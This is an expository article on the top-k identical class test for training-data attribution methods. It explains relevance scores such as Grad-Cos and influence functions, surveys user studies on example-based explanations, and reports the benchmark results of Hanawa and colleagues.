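# The top-k identical class test for training-data attribution

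## Explaining a prediction by pointing to training examples

Training-data attribution scores training examples by their relevance to, or effect on, one output of a trained model. It is part of explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning systems. Much of that field works on feature attribution, which identifies the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that drove a prediction. Training-data attribution instead identifies examples the model learned from. The top-k identical class test is a simple check on training-data attribution methods for classifiers. It requires each of the k highest-ranked training examples to have the label that the model predicted.

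Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into classes such as cat, dog and frog labels a new photograph "cat". An attribution method then scores every photograph in the training set and returns the highest-scoring ones. If these are labeled "cat", the user can read them as a justification: the new image is a cat because it resembles earlier images that were cats. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a similarity-based explanation and likens it to the way people decide by recalling past experience. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) applies the same kind of explanation to 172 mathematics journals in four quality categories, justifying a journal's placement in category A by pointing to another journal with similar citation scores that already has an A.

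### From a test input to a ranking

A training example is a pair $z = (x, y)$ of an input $x$ and its label $y$. The classifier gives each class a probability $p(y \mid x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The predicted label $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest probability, whether or not it is correct, so an explanation sometimes has to account for a mistake. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) shows a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images look like 6s but are all labeled 0, which explains the mistake quite well.

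The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $\ell(z; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$. The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small, and ends with the values $\hat{\theta}$. The gradient of the loss, $g = \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \hat{\theta})$, is a vector that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

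A new photograph has no label, so Hanawa and colleagues pair it with the model's prediction and treat $z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}})$ as the example to explain. An attribution method scores this pair against each training example, giving a relevance score $R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}})$. The training examples are then ranked from the highest score to the lowest.

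### The relevance scores

The main scores differ in which vectors they compare and how. In the table, $\phi$ is a vector that describes an input, $g$ is a loss gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The subscript $t$ marks the test input and $i$ marks the training example.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $-\lVert \phi_t - \phi_i \rVert^2$ | the two vectors lie close together |
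| Cosine | $\cos(\phi_t, \phi_i) = \dfrac{\langle \phi_t, \phi_i \rangle}{\lVert \phi_t \rVert \, \lVert \phi_i \rVert}$ | the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths |
| Dot product | $\langle \phi_t, \phi_i \rangle$ | the vectors point roughly the same way and the training vector is long |
| Grad-Dot | $\langle g_t, g_i \rangle$ | a small training step on the example would lower the loss on the test input |
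| Grad-Cos | $\cos(g_t, g_i)$ | the two examples call for the same direction of change in the parameters |
| Influence function | $\langle g_t, H^{-1} g_i \rangle$ | removing the example would raise the loss on the test input |
| Relative influence | $\cos(H^{-1/2} g_t, H^{-1/2} g_i)$ | the example matters for this input in proportion to its effect on the model at large |

For distance, cosine and dot product, the vector $\phi$ can be the raw input. The ranking then doesn't depend on the model, and Hanawa and colleagues include this version only as a naive baseline. More useful choices are the activations of the last hidden layer, which the network computes just before its output, or the activations of all hidden layers joined together. None of these versions uses the training example's label.

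The choice between cosine and dot product can reverse a ranking. Suppose the test vector is (1, 1) and two training vectors are (2, 2) and (10, 0). The cosine is 1 for (2, 2) and about 0.71 for (10, 0), so (2, 2) ranks first, as it does by distance. The dot products are 4 and 10, so (10, 0) ranks first because it is much longer.

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos compare gradients. Hanawa and colleagues credit both to earlier work, chiefly to Charpiat and colleagues, whose *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) defines similarity by how well a network can tell two inputs apart. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) restates the idea in words: if a change of parameters alters the output for one input, how much does it alter the output for the other? With loss gradients the reasoning is short. One small training step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ moves the parameters to $\hat{\theta}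 - \eta g_i$, and to first order the loss on the test input changes by

$$\ell(z_t; \hat{\theta} - \eta g_i) - \ell(z_t; \hat{\theta}) \approx -\eta \langle g_t, g_i \rangle.$$

A large positive dot product therefore means that training on the example would lower the loss on the test input. Grad-Cos divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it compares only their directions. The loss and its gradient depend on the label, so both scores depend on the training example's class as well as its content.

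The influence function estimates the effect of having trained on an example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from robust statistics to modern classifiers. They start by giving one training example a slightly larger weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and ask how the best parameters move. The answer is

$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i .$$

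Removing an example from a training set of $n$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the parameters shift by about $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i$. Multiplying by the test gradient gives the change in test loss, $\frac{1}{n} \langle g_t, H^{-1} g_i \rangle$. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. The estimated effect is small where the training loss curves steeply, because the other examples limit how far the parameters move. Where the loss is nearly flat, one example can move them a long way. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the score, so helpful examples have negative scores. The table uses the sign convention of Hanawa and colleagues, in which a high score means the example supported the prediction.

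For a network with millions of parameters, the Hessian $H$ is too large to form and invert directly. Koh and Liang approximate the product $H^{-1} g_t$ once for each test input, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. The Fisher kernel uses the same formula with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. That matrix averages products of gradients over the possible labels, weighting each label by the probability the model assigns to it.

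Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed in *RelatIF* that plain influence is a flawed explanation in practice because it often returns outliers and mislabelled examples. An example with a high loss tends to have a large effect on the whole model. For 10,000 test images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the five most influential training images for each test image came from a pool of only 4,869 images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence corrects for this by dividing an example's influence on the test input by the square root of its influence on its own loss, which is large for outliers. The pool then grew to 26,430 images, with an average probability of 0.928. For a fixed test input, relative influence ranks training examples in the same order as the cosine in the table, because the two differ only by a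 factor that is the same for every training example.

### Two questions a ranking may answer

A ranking of training examples can be meant to show resemblance, meaning which examples the model treats as similar to the input, or cause, meaning which examples changed the prediction by being in the training set. The same list of cat photographs can look like either kind of ranking.

Cosine similarity and distance between hidden-layer representations measure resemblance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims only resemblance for its own method, which retrieves the training data closest to an output in the model's internal representation. The paper notes that a claim of influence would require estimating what retraining would have produced.

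The influence function estimates the causal effect of a training example on a prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. Leave-one-out retraining measures this effect directly, but it requires one training run per example. *Concept Influence* (2026) places attribution methods on a range from those that retrain the model on many subsets of the data to those that estimate the result from gradients. The derivation of the influence function estimate assumes a convex loss and a model trained to the minimum, conditions that rarely hold in modern deep learning, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). Trajectory-based methods relax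 these assumptions by following the model's updates during training.

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos are harder to classify as measures of causal effect or of resemblance. Grad-Dot is derived from the effect of taking one extra training step on the example, starting from the finished model. This effect is causal, but it differs from the effect of the example's presence during training. Grad-Cos discards the size of the step, so it is probably best read as a measure of resemblance.

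An experiment by Koh and Liang shows that a training example can share a test image's label and still harm the prediction. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined the influence of the training images on a test image of a 7. Many of the training 7s were harmful, meaning that removing one would have lowered the loss on the test image. One such 7 was so unlike the test image in the model's representation that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of the formula, which reduces it to Grad-Dot, every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, which misstated the effect of many of them.

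Papers on the subject do not always distinguish similarity from influence. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes ranking by cosine, Euclidean distance or dot product as a way to find the "most influential" training samples, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which covers image generators, notes that visual similarity does not necessarily capture what would happen if the training data were different. *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, by Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, defines similarity by causal effect. It counts two training cases as similar if leaving out either one yields the same probability model. The common similarity scores do not have that property by default.

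### Origins in case-based explanation

Explaining by example is older than deep learning and comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving the most similar past cases. According to Keane and Kenny, two groups working in parallel first used it to explain a separate neural network in 1999. In South Korea, Shin and colleagues paired a network that made the predictions with a nearest-neighbour search that explained them. In the United States, Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They computed the Euclidean distance between a new patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every training case, then presented the closest cases. This is the table's distance score applied to a hidden layer. Caruana and colleagues reported no detailed results or user trials.

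Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, argue that a real case is persuasive because its truth is rarely in doubt, whereas users may not understand or accept a rule. They cite a 2003 study by Cunningham and colleagues in which people found case-based explanations more convincing than rule-based ones in some domains. Their system varies the features of an input, records the network's prediction for each variant, and fits a linear model to the results. It then uses the model's coefficients to weight the features when searching for the nearest case, which can change the case it finds.

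Nugent and Cunningham also warn that a novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. Hüllermeier similarly argues that a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as a reason for the other. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle conclude in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (2005) that the most similar case alone is often not enough. In their preliminary user evaluation, what mattered was that the system was right, and notes of caution appeared to damage confidence. The evidence on users is thin. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests in the literature they examined.

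### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to its user, and its faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation misrepresents the model.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

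Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its explanations may read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the other model reached its decisions. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation to be perhaps the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

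Hanawa and colleagues proposed the identical class test as a minimal requirement for plausibility. The label is the part of a training example that a user can check at a glance, and the user can check more examples than the first. Hüllermeier expects users to have more trust when several neighbours come from one class, and to see the prediction as uncertain when the classes are mixed.

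## What the test requires and why

The top-k identical class test extends a simpler test that is limited to the highest-ranked training example. Neither test uses the true class of the test input.

### The two definitions

The identical class test applies to the training example with the highest relevance score. Hanawa and colleagues write the requirement as

$$\arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = (\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \implies \bar{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}},$$

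where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set. In words, the first example in the ranking must carry the predicted label.

For the top-k identical class test, let $\bar{y}^{\,j}$ be the label of the example with the $j$-th largest score. The requirement is then

$$\bar{y}^{\,j} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}} \quad \text{for every } j \in \{1, \dots, k\}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the same as the identical class test. For larger $k$, one example with a different label among the first $k$ is enough to fail the test.

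Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and an attribution method returns ten training photographs in this order:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | frog | cat |
| Top-k test with k at this rank | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The ranking passes the identical class test, and it passes the top-k test up to $k = 3$. It fails at every larger $k$ because there is a dog in fourth place. Eight of the ten labels agree with the prediction, but the top-10 test requires all ten to agree. A ranking with a dog first and then nine cats would fail at every $k$, even though nine of its ten labels agree.

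Under each definition, the explanation for a test input either passes or fails. To score a method, Hanawa and colleagues apply the test to 500 inputs and report the success rate, the share of inputs that pass. They set no minimum rate, so a method's result is a matter of degree.

### The argument from plausibility

If the top example for a "cat" prediction is a dog, the explanation becomes "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog", which Hanawa and colleagues call nonsensical. They cite algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They argue that a user who receives such an explanation will think the model is wrong, even when its prediction is right, and will eventually ignore the model. An attribution method that produces such explanations therefore fails a minimal requirement of plausibility.

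"Minimal" means that passing is necessary for a convincing explanation but doesn't guarantee one. A retrieved example can have the right label and still look irrelevant. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) argues that a model's measure of similarity must also match the one people use.

Hanawa and colleagues give an example of a broken explanation. A news classifier assigned a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll to the class "World". The nearest training headline, by distance in the last hidden layer, was about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and Florida and had the label "Sci/Tech". Grad-Cos instead returned a headline about a poll that put George W. Bush two points ahead of Kerry, with the label "World". Few readers would accept the hurricane headline as a reason for the classification. The label is part of the problem,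 but the headline would be a poor reason even if it were labeled "World".

An example with a different label can still be reasonable. It makes sense to tell a user, "This is probably a cat, though it also resembles this dog." The different label is a contradiction only when the example is meant to support the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues limit their tests to supporting examples, and treat counter-examples as a separate type that needs its own evaluation.

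They ran no user study, and no published study appears to have tested directly whether a top example with the wrong label makes people distrust a classifier. In a related experiment, reported in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label an image as baseball. After a first block of 20 images, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours. The researchers chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. In the final block, the group with neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 outputs correctly, and the other group predicted 12.8. The advantage of seeing neighbours was largest on images where most neighbours matched the classifier's output, and the group that saw them did worse where few matched.

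People in this experiment evidently read the neighbours' classes as a clue to the classifier's output, which fits the first step of the argument. Neighbours of the wrong class also lowered participants' accuracy in judging for themselves whether an image showed baseball, from 98.9% in the first block to about 93% in the later ones. They were slightly less confident in their predictions of the classifier than the other group, at 4.75 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale. The experiment did not measure whether they would have stopped using the classifier.

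For that step, Hanawa and colleagues rely on *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants in its five studies forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or their own (in one study, another participant's) would determine a cash bonus. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true outcomes before choosing. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers.

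Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. Across the studies, the 741 participants who saw forecasts from both the model and a human were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing a human's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

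These results concern wrong forecasts, not odd explanations of correct predictions. A user who sees a photograph of a cat, the prediction "cat" and a training image of a dog offered in support can tell that the prediction is right, and may blame the explanation method while still trusting the classifier. The aversion also has limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

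Studies give mixed support to the idea that bad explanations make people distrust a model. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that trust in a classifier of handwritten digits depended on how many errors people saw, and that example-based explanations had no significant effect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) gives more support to Hanawa and colleagues. People trusted a classifier with 76% accuracy most when its explanations were faithful, and mistrusted it most when their fidelity was low. Explanations made no difference to trust in a very poor classifier. Neither study isolated examples with the wrong label, so the claim that users will "start to ignore the models" remains a reasonable guess.

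### Why the requirement extends to several examples

Hanawa and colleagues say the test should go beyond the first example because users can be more confident in an output when several training examples support it. The first few examples should therefore all carry the predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues cite no evidence for this claim about confidence, but there is some evidence that people want more than one example.

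Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 31 developers of machine-learning models. Each developer imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model, and chose how many training examples, from one to ten, to inspect for a given error. They showed a statistically significant preference for ten, the maximum. This supports showing ten examples, but it doesn't imply that all ten should have the same label, because the developers were investigating errors and a mixture of labels can be useful for that.

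Ordinary users may want fewer examples. Interviews in the same project suggested that developers care a great deal about training data, while people who only use a system generally have little interest in it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) also found that end-users and developers have different priorities. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) shows users at most five neighbours, on the grounds that explanations of ten or more images are hard to interpret. A top-10 test may therefore cover more examples than a typical user would look at.

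Raising users' confidence is also a doubtful goal when the model is wrong. In the user study in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were fairly confident in correct outputs whatever explanation they saw. On incorrect outputs, their confidence tended to rise as they were shown more explanation.

### Cases that strain the definition

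The test compares the labels of the retrieved training examples with the model's prediction, so when the prediction is wrong, those examples must have the predicted label rather than the correct one. Hanawa and colleagues' news classifier labeled a headline about IBM hiring more workers "Business", although its true class was "Sci/Tech". Grad-Cos returned a headline about IBM's third quarter with the label "Business", which passes. Distance over all hidden layers returned one about a Microsoft settlement with the label "Sci/Tech", which fails even though that label is correct for the test headline.

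This is sensible if the purpose is to explain why the model predicted "Business", but less so if the user has to decide whether to accept the prediction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested that decision with 60 people and a bird-species classifier. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw five training images from the predicted species, which passes the top-5 test by construction. The other group saw the nearest image from each of the five most probable species, which fails it by construction.

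| What users saw | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five images of the predicted species | 22.28% | 90.99% | 54.55% |
| One image from each of five probable species | 49.31% | 79.78% | 64.58% |

The explanations that fail the test led to better decisions overall, but they also made users doubt correct predictions more. Users still accepted about four fifths of the classifier's correct labels. The comparison is a serious objection to treating label agreement as a general measure of a good explanation. If anything, it confirms the narrower claim that agreeing examples are more convincing, because they convinced people of wrong predictions too. *Play MNIST For Me!* also found that example-based explanations made misclassifications seem more correct.

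Other forms of explanation may be better at exposing errors. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), helpful examples reinforced people's existing beliefs when the classifier was right. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, helped people notice when the classifier was wrong.

If a training example is mislabelled, the test result can conflict with what a user sees, because the test uses the label recorded in the training set while the user also sees what is in the photograph. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog" and ranks first for a "cat" prediction. The result counts as a failure, although the picture would look like good support. Conversely, a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" would pass.

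Such errors matter more as $k$ grows. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, and a method always retrieves ten real cats for a "cat" prediction. All ten labels will be "cat" with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 0.82. The method would fail the top-10 test on about 18% of these inputs, even though every image it retrieved was of a cat. Some users would even want the mislabelled examples. In the interviews by Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, two participants were interested in finding faulty training data.

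**The input lies between two classes.** A classifier may give a photograph a probability of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog". The definition treats this prediction the same as one made with a probability of 0.99. But a ranking of ten cats would hide how close the decision was, while one with five cats and five dogs could show it. One developer in the same interviews asked for examples near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another, because they help in understanding the model's behaviour. A method that supplied them would score lower on the inputs where they are most informative.

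A test input can pass only if its predicted class has at least $k$ training examples, however the training examples are ranked. The highest possible success rate is therefore the share of test inputs that meet this condition. Hanawa and colleagues use $k = 10$, and their smallest training set has 423 examples in four classes, or about 106 per class on average, so the limit is unlikely to affect their results. The bird data in *PCNN* has 5,994 training images for 200 species, or about 30 each, so nearly every input would fail a top-50 test.

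A large $k$ can make an accurate method fail even when $k$ is smaller than the class. As $k$ approaches the class size, a method can pass only by ranking almost every member of the class above every example from outside it, including members that are atypical or that harmed the prediction. An accurate influence ranking would place the harmful ones low, as with many of the 7s in Koh and Liang's experiment. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping $k$ well below the size of the smallest class.

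### Nearest-neighbour classification

A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an input the label of the closest training example, or the most common label among the closest $k$. Like the identical class test, it uses the labels of the top-ranked examples, but its accuracy is measured against the true label rather than the network's prediction. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat" and the nearest training example is a dog, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would be right, but the identical class test would record a failure. If the nearest example were a cat, both results would be reversed.

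Hanawa and colleagues stress this difference. Earlier comparisons of similarity measures looked for the ones that improve classification accuracy, so their findings don't carry over directly to explanation. For scores that ignore labels, such as distance, the success rate and the accuracy of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier can differ only on inputs that the model gets wrong, so the gap between them can't exceed the model's error rate. That limit is two percentage points for Hanawa and colleagues' convolutional network on handwritten digits, which was 98% accurate, and 65 points for their logistic regression on CIFAR10, which was 35% accurate. This reasoning doesn't apply to gradient-based scores, because they need a label for the test input before they can rank anything.

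The top-k test can reject even the true basis of a prediction. A classifier that takes a vote among 20 neighbours may predict "cat" because 11 of them are cats and 9 are dogs. Listing those 20 examples explains the prediction exactly, but the list fails the top-20 test. The bird and image classifiers in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* use this kind of vote. Their explanations meet the label requirement because they show only neighbours from the predicted class, up to five of them. The neighbours from other classes still affect the displayed confidence score, which is the fraction of the 20 neighbours that belong to the predicted class.

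### Neighbour agreement as a measure of trust

That confidence score uses label agreement to judge the prediction, whereas the identical class test uses it to judge the attribution method. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, developed the former use in detail. For each layer of a trained network, they find the $k$ training examples whose representations are closest to that of the input, with $k = 75$ in their experiments. They then count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from a candidate label $j$. If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbour labels at layer $\lambda$, this count, the nonconformity, is

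$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left| \{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\} \right|.$$

A raw count of disagreeing neighbours, called the nonconformity, is hard to interpret, so it is compared with the counts for a calibration set, a group of labeled examples kept out of training. The score for label $j$ is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high. The label with the highest score is the prediction, and its score is called the credibility. Suppose 30 neighbours disagree with the label "cat". If 600 of 750 calibration examples have a count of 30 or more, the score for "cat" is 0.8. If 200 neighbours disagree and only 15 calibration examples have a count of 200 or more, the score is 0.02, which means the training data gives a prediction of "cat" very little support.

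On three image datasets, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. It helped most on inputs unlike the training data, such as distorted images or images from unfamiliar classes. Average credibility on these inputs was below 10%, compared with a confidence of 20–50% based on the networks' own output probabilities.

When a model classifies an image as a cat and one of the retrieved neighbours is a dog, Papernot and McDaniel treat the dog as a warning about the prediction, while the identical class test counts it against the retrieval method. A single ranking isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Comparing several methods on the same inputs helps, because differences in their success rates can't then come from some methods having harder inputs. But a method that always returned examples with matching labels would have a perfect success rate and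 could never provide this warning.

People use such warnings. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants saw two examples with each prediction and tended to notice whether the AI system had been wrong on those examples. They took errors as a sign that the new prediction might be unreliable.

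## How the score changes between the first example and the first ten

An attribution method can score well on the first training example and badly on the first ten. Part of the drop occurs because all ten examples must match the test example's class, which is less likely than a single match. The rest depends on the method and the data.

### Four ways to score a ranking

Let $a_j$ be 1 if the training example at rank $j$ carries the predicted label, and 0 if it doesn't. The identical class test scores an input as $a_1$. The top-k test multiplies the first $k$ values, so a single 0 makes the whole product 0:

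$$T_k = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_k .$$

The label share at $k$ is more lenient. It averages the same values:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j .$$

Averaging any of these scores over the test inputs gives the method's result, which for $a_1$ and $T_k$ is the success rate.

Coverage is the label share with $k$ set to the number of training examples in the predicted class. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports a coverage rate beside accuracy when it tests whether methods trace a test example to training examples of the same class. Perfect coverage means that every member of the class ranks above every non-member. With 5,000 training images in ten equal classes, coverage uses the top 500 images in the ranking. It measures how cleanly a method separates the classes over the whole training set, which may interest a researcher, but 500 images are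 too many for a readable explanation.

The earlier ranking of eight cats, a dog and a frog scores 1 on the first example, 0 on the top-10 test and 0.8 on label share. Moving the dog to first place lowers the first score to 0 but leaves the other two unchanged, because they don't depend on the order within the first $k$ examples, even though a reader looks at the list from the top.

A success rate on the top-k test says surprisingly little about the label share. Every input that passes has a label share of 1, and every input that fails has at least one disagreeing label out of $k$. Averaged over inputs, the two scores therefore satisfy

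$$T_k \le S_k \le 1 - \frac{1 - T_k}{k}.$$

A top-10 success rate of zero is compatible with any label share from 0 to 0.9. The main drawback of the strict rule is that a method that always gets nine out of ten labels right has the same success rate as one that gets none right.

### What a random ranking would score

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance level for the identical class test. With $C$ classes of equal size, a method that assigns random scores should pass on $1/C$ of inputs. The same reasoning applies at every rank, so the expected label share and coverage are also $1/C$. Such a method passes the top-k test only when all $k$ labels agree by chance.

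| Scoring rule | Chance level, $C$ equal classes | With $C = 10$ and $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| First example | $1/C$ | 0.1 |
| All of the first $k$ | about $C^{-k}$ | one in ten billion |
| Label share at $k$ | $1/C$ | 0.1 |
| Coverage | $1/C$ | 0.1 |

The value $C^{-k}$ is slightly too high, because a ranking never repeats an example, so each match leaves one fewer example of that class to rank next. The true value is about 8% lower with 500 images in each of ten classes, and about 28% lower with 423 examples across four classes. Neither correction matters because $C^{-k}$ is already so small.

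Unequal classes matter much more. If a fraction $\pi_c$ of the training examples and a fraction $\rho_c$ of the predictions belong to class $c$, a random ranking passes the top-k test at a rate of about

$$\sum_c \rho_c \, \pi_c^{\,k} .$$

Suppose 90% of the training examples are "healthy" and 10% are "ill", and the classifier predicts the two labels in the same proportions. A random ranking then passes the test on 82% of inputs when only the first example is checked and on 31% when the first ten are checked. A top-10 success rate of 0.31 is therefore no better than chance here, although it would be far above chance with ten equally common classes.

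Chance levels describe a method with no information. A natural benchmark for an informative method assumes that the label at each rank agrees with probability $p$, independently of the other ranks, which gives a success rate of $p^k$. At $k = 10$, a method with 0.99 agreement per rank passes 90% of the time, and one with 0.90 passes 35% of the time. Passing half the time requires about 0.93 per rank.

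### The founding experiment

Hanawa and colleagues published their experiment in 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Classes | Training examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | CNN, logistic regression |
| CIFAR10 | small photographs | 10 | 5,000 | MobileNetV2, CNN, logistic regression |
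| TREC | questions, by category | 6 | 2,726 | Bi-LSTM, logistic regression |
| AGNews | news items, by section | 4 | 6,000 | Bi-LSTM, logistic regression |
| Vehicle | vehicles, from 18 features | 4 | 423 | MLP, logistic regression |
| Segment | image regions such as sky or window, from 19 features | 7 | 924 | MLP, logistic regression |

This makes 13 dataset-model pairs. The CNN is a small convolutional network with about 12,000 parameters, and MobileNetV2 is a larger one with 2.2 million. The Bi-LSTM reads a sentence in both directions, and the MLP is a plain three-layer network.

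The test was run ten times for each pair. In each run, the model was trained on a random subset of the training data, and every example in that subset was scored against each of 500 test inputs drawn for that run. The published figures are the means and standard deviations of the ten success rates. If a method's true rate is 0.5, the choice of 500 inputs alone moves the result of one run by about 0.02, so gaps of that size in a single run mean little.

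Hanawa and colleagues trained the CIFAR10 models on the full training set and then again on a subset of 5,000 images, because training on the 5,000 alone sharply reduced accuracy. The attribution methods ranked only those 5,000, a tenth of the images used to train the models. This limit hardly affects a comparison of labels, but it would matter for any claim about what caused a prediction.

Grad-Cos has by far the highest average on the identical class test. Hanawa and colleagues give no averages for the top-10 test, so the last column below is the mean of their results for the individual pairs.

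| Relevance score | Pairs | First example | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 13 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 7 | 0.888 | 0.64 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 7 | 0.880 | 0.62 |
| Relative influence | 12 | 0.779 | 0.52 |
| Grad-Dot | 13 | 0.701 | 0.45 |
| Distance, raw input | 13 | 0.615 | 0.24 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 7 | 0.579 | 0.43 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.372 | 0.04 |
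| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.226 | 0.02 |

The rows don't all cover the same pairs. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so the hidden-layer scores cover only the seven networks. The influence function and the Fisher kernel have no results for MobileNetV2 because inverting the matrix took too long. On the seven networks alone, Grad-Cos averages 0.99 on the first example and 0.93 on the first ten, so easier pairs don't explain its lead over last-layer cosine.

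The averages also mix four-class problems with ten-class ones. If all the classes were equal in size, a random ranking would average about 0.16 on the first example. The Fisher kernel averages 0.226, which is only a little better. The influence function does better on the first example, but on the first ten its success rate rounds to 0.00 on seven of its twelve pairs.

Some methods beat Grad-Cos on individual networks when the test covers ten examples. On MobileNetV2, Grad-Cos scores 0.92, while distance, cosine and dot product in the last hidden layer all score 0.98. On the MNIST network, it scores 0.95 against 0.97 for last-layer cosine. Grad-Cos still leads the averages because its top-10 rate is at least 0.84 on every pair, whereas last-layer cosine falls to 0.22 on the Vehicle network.

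### Why the fall differs from $p^k$

Some individual results are far from what independent ranks would give. The last column below shows the success rate on the first example raised to the tenth power, which is the rate expected for the first ten if ranks were independent.

| Dataset and model | Relevance score | First example | First ten | $p^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CNN | Grad-Cos | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
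| CIFAR10, CNN | Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR10, CNN | Grad-Dot | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| MNIST, CNN | Distance, raw input | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
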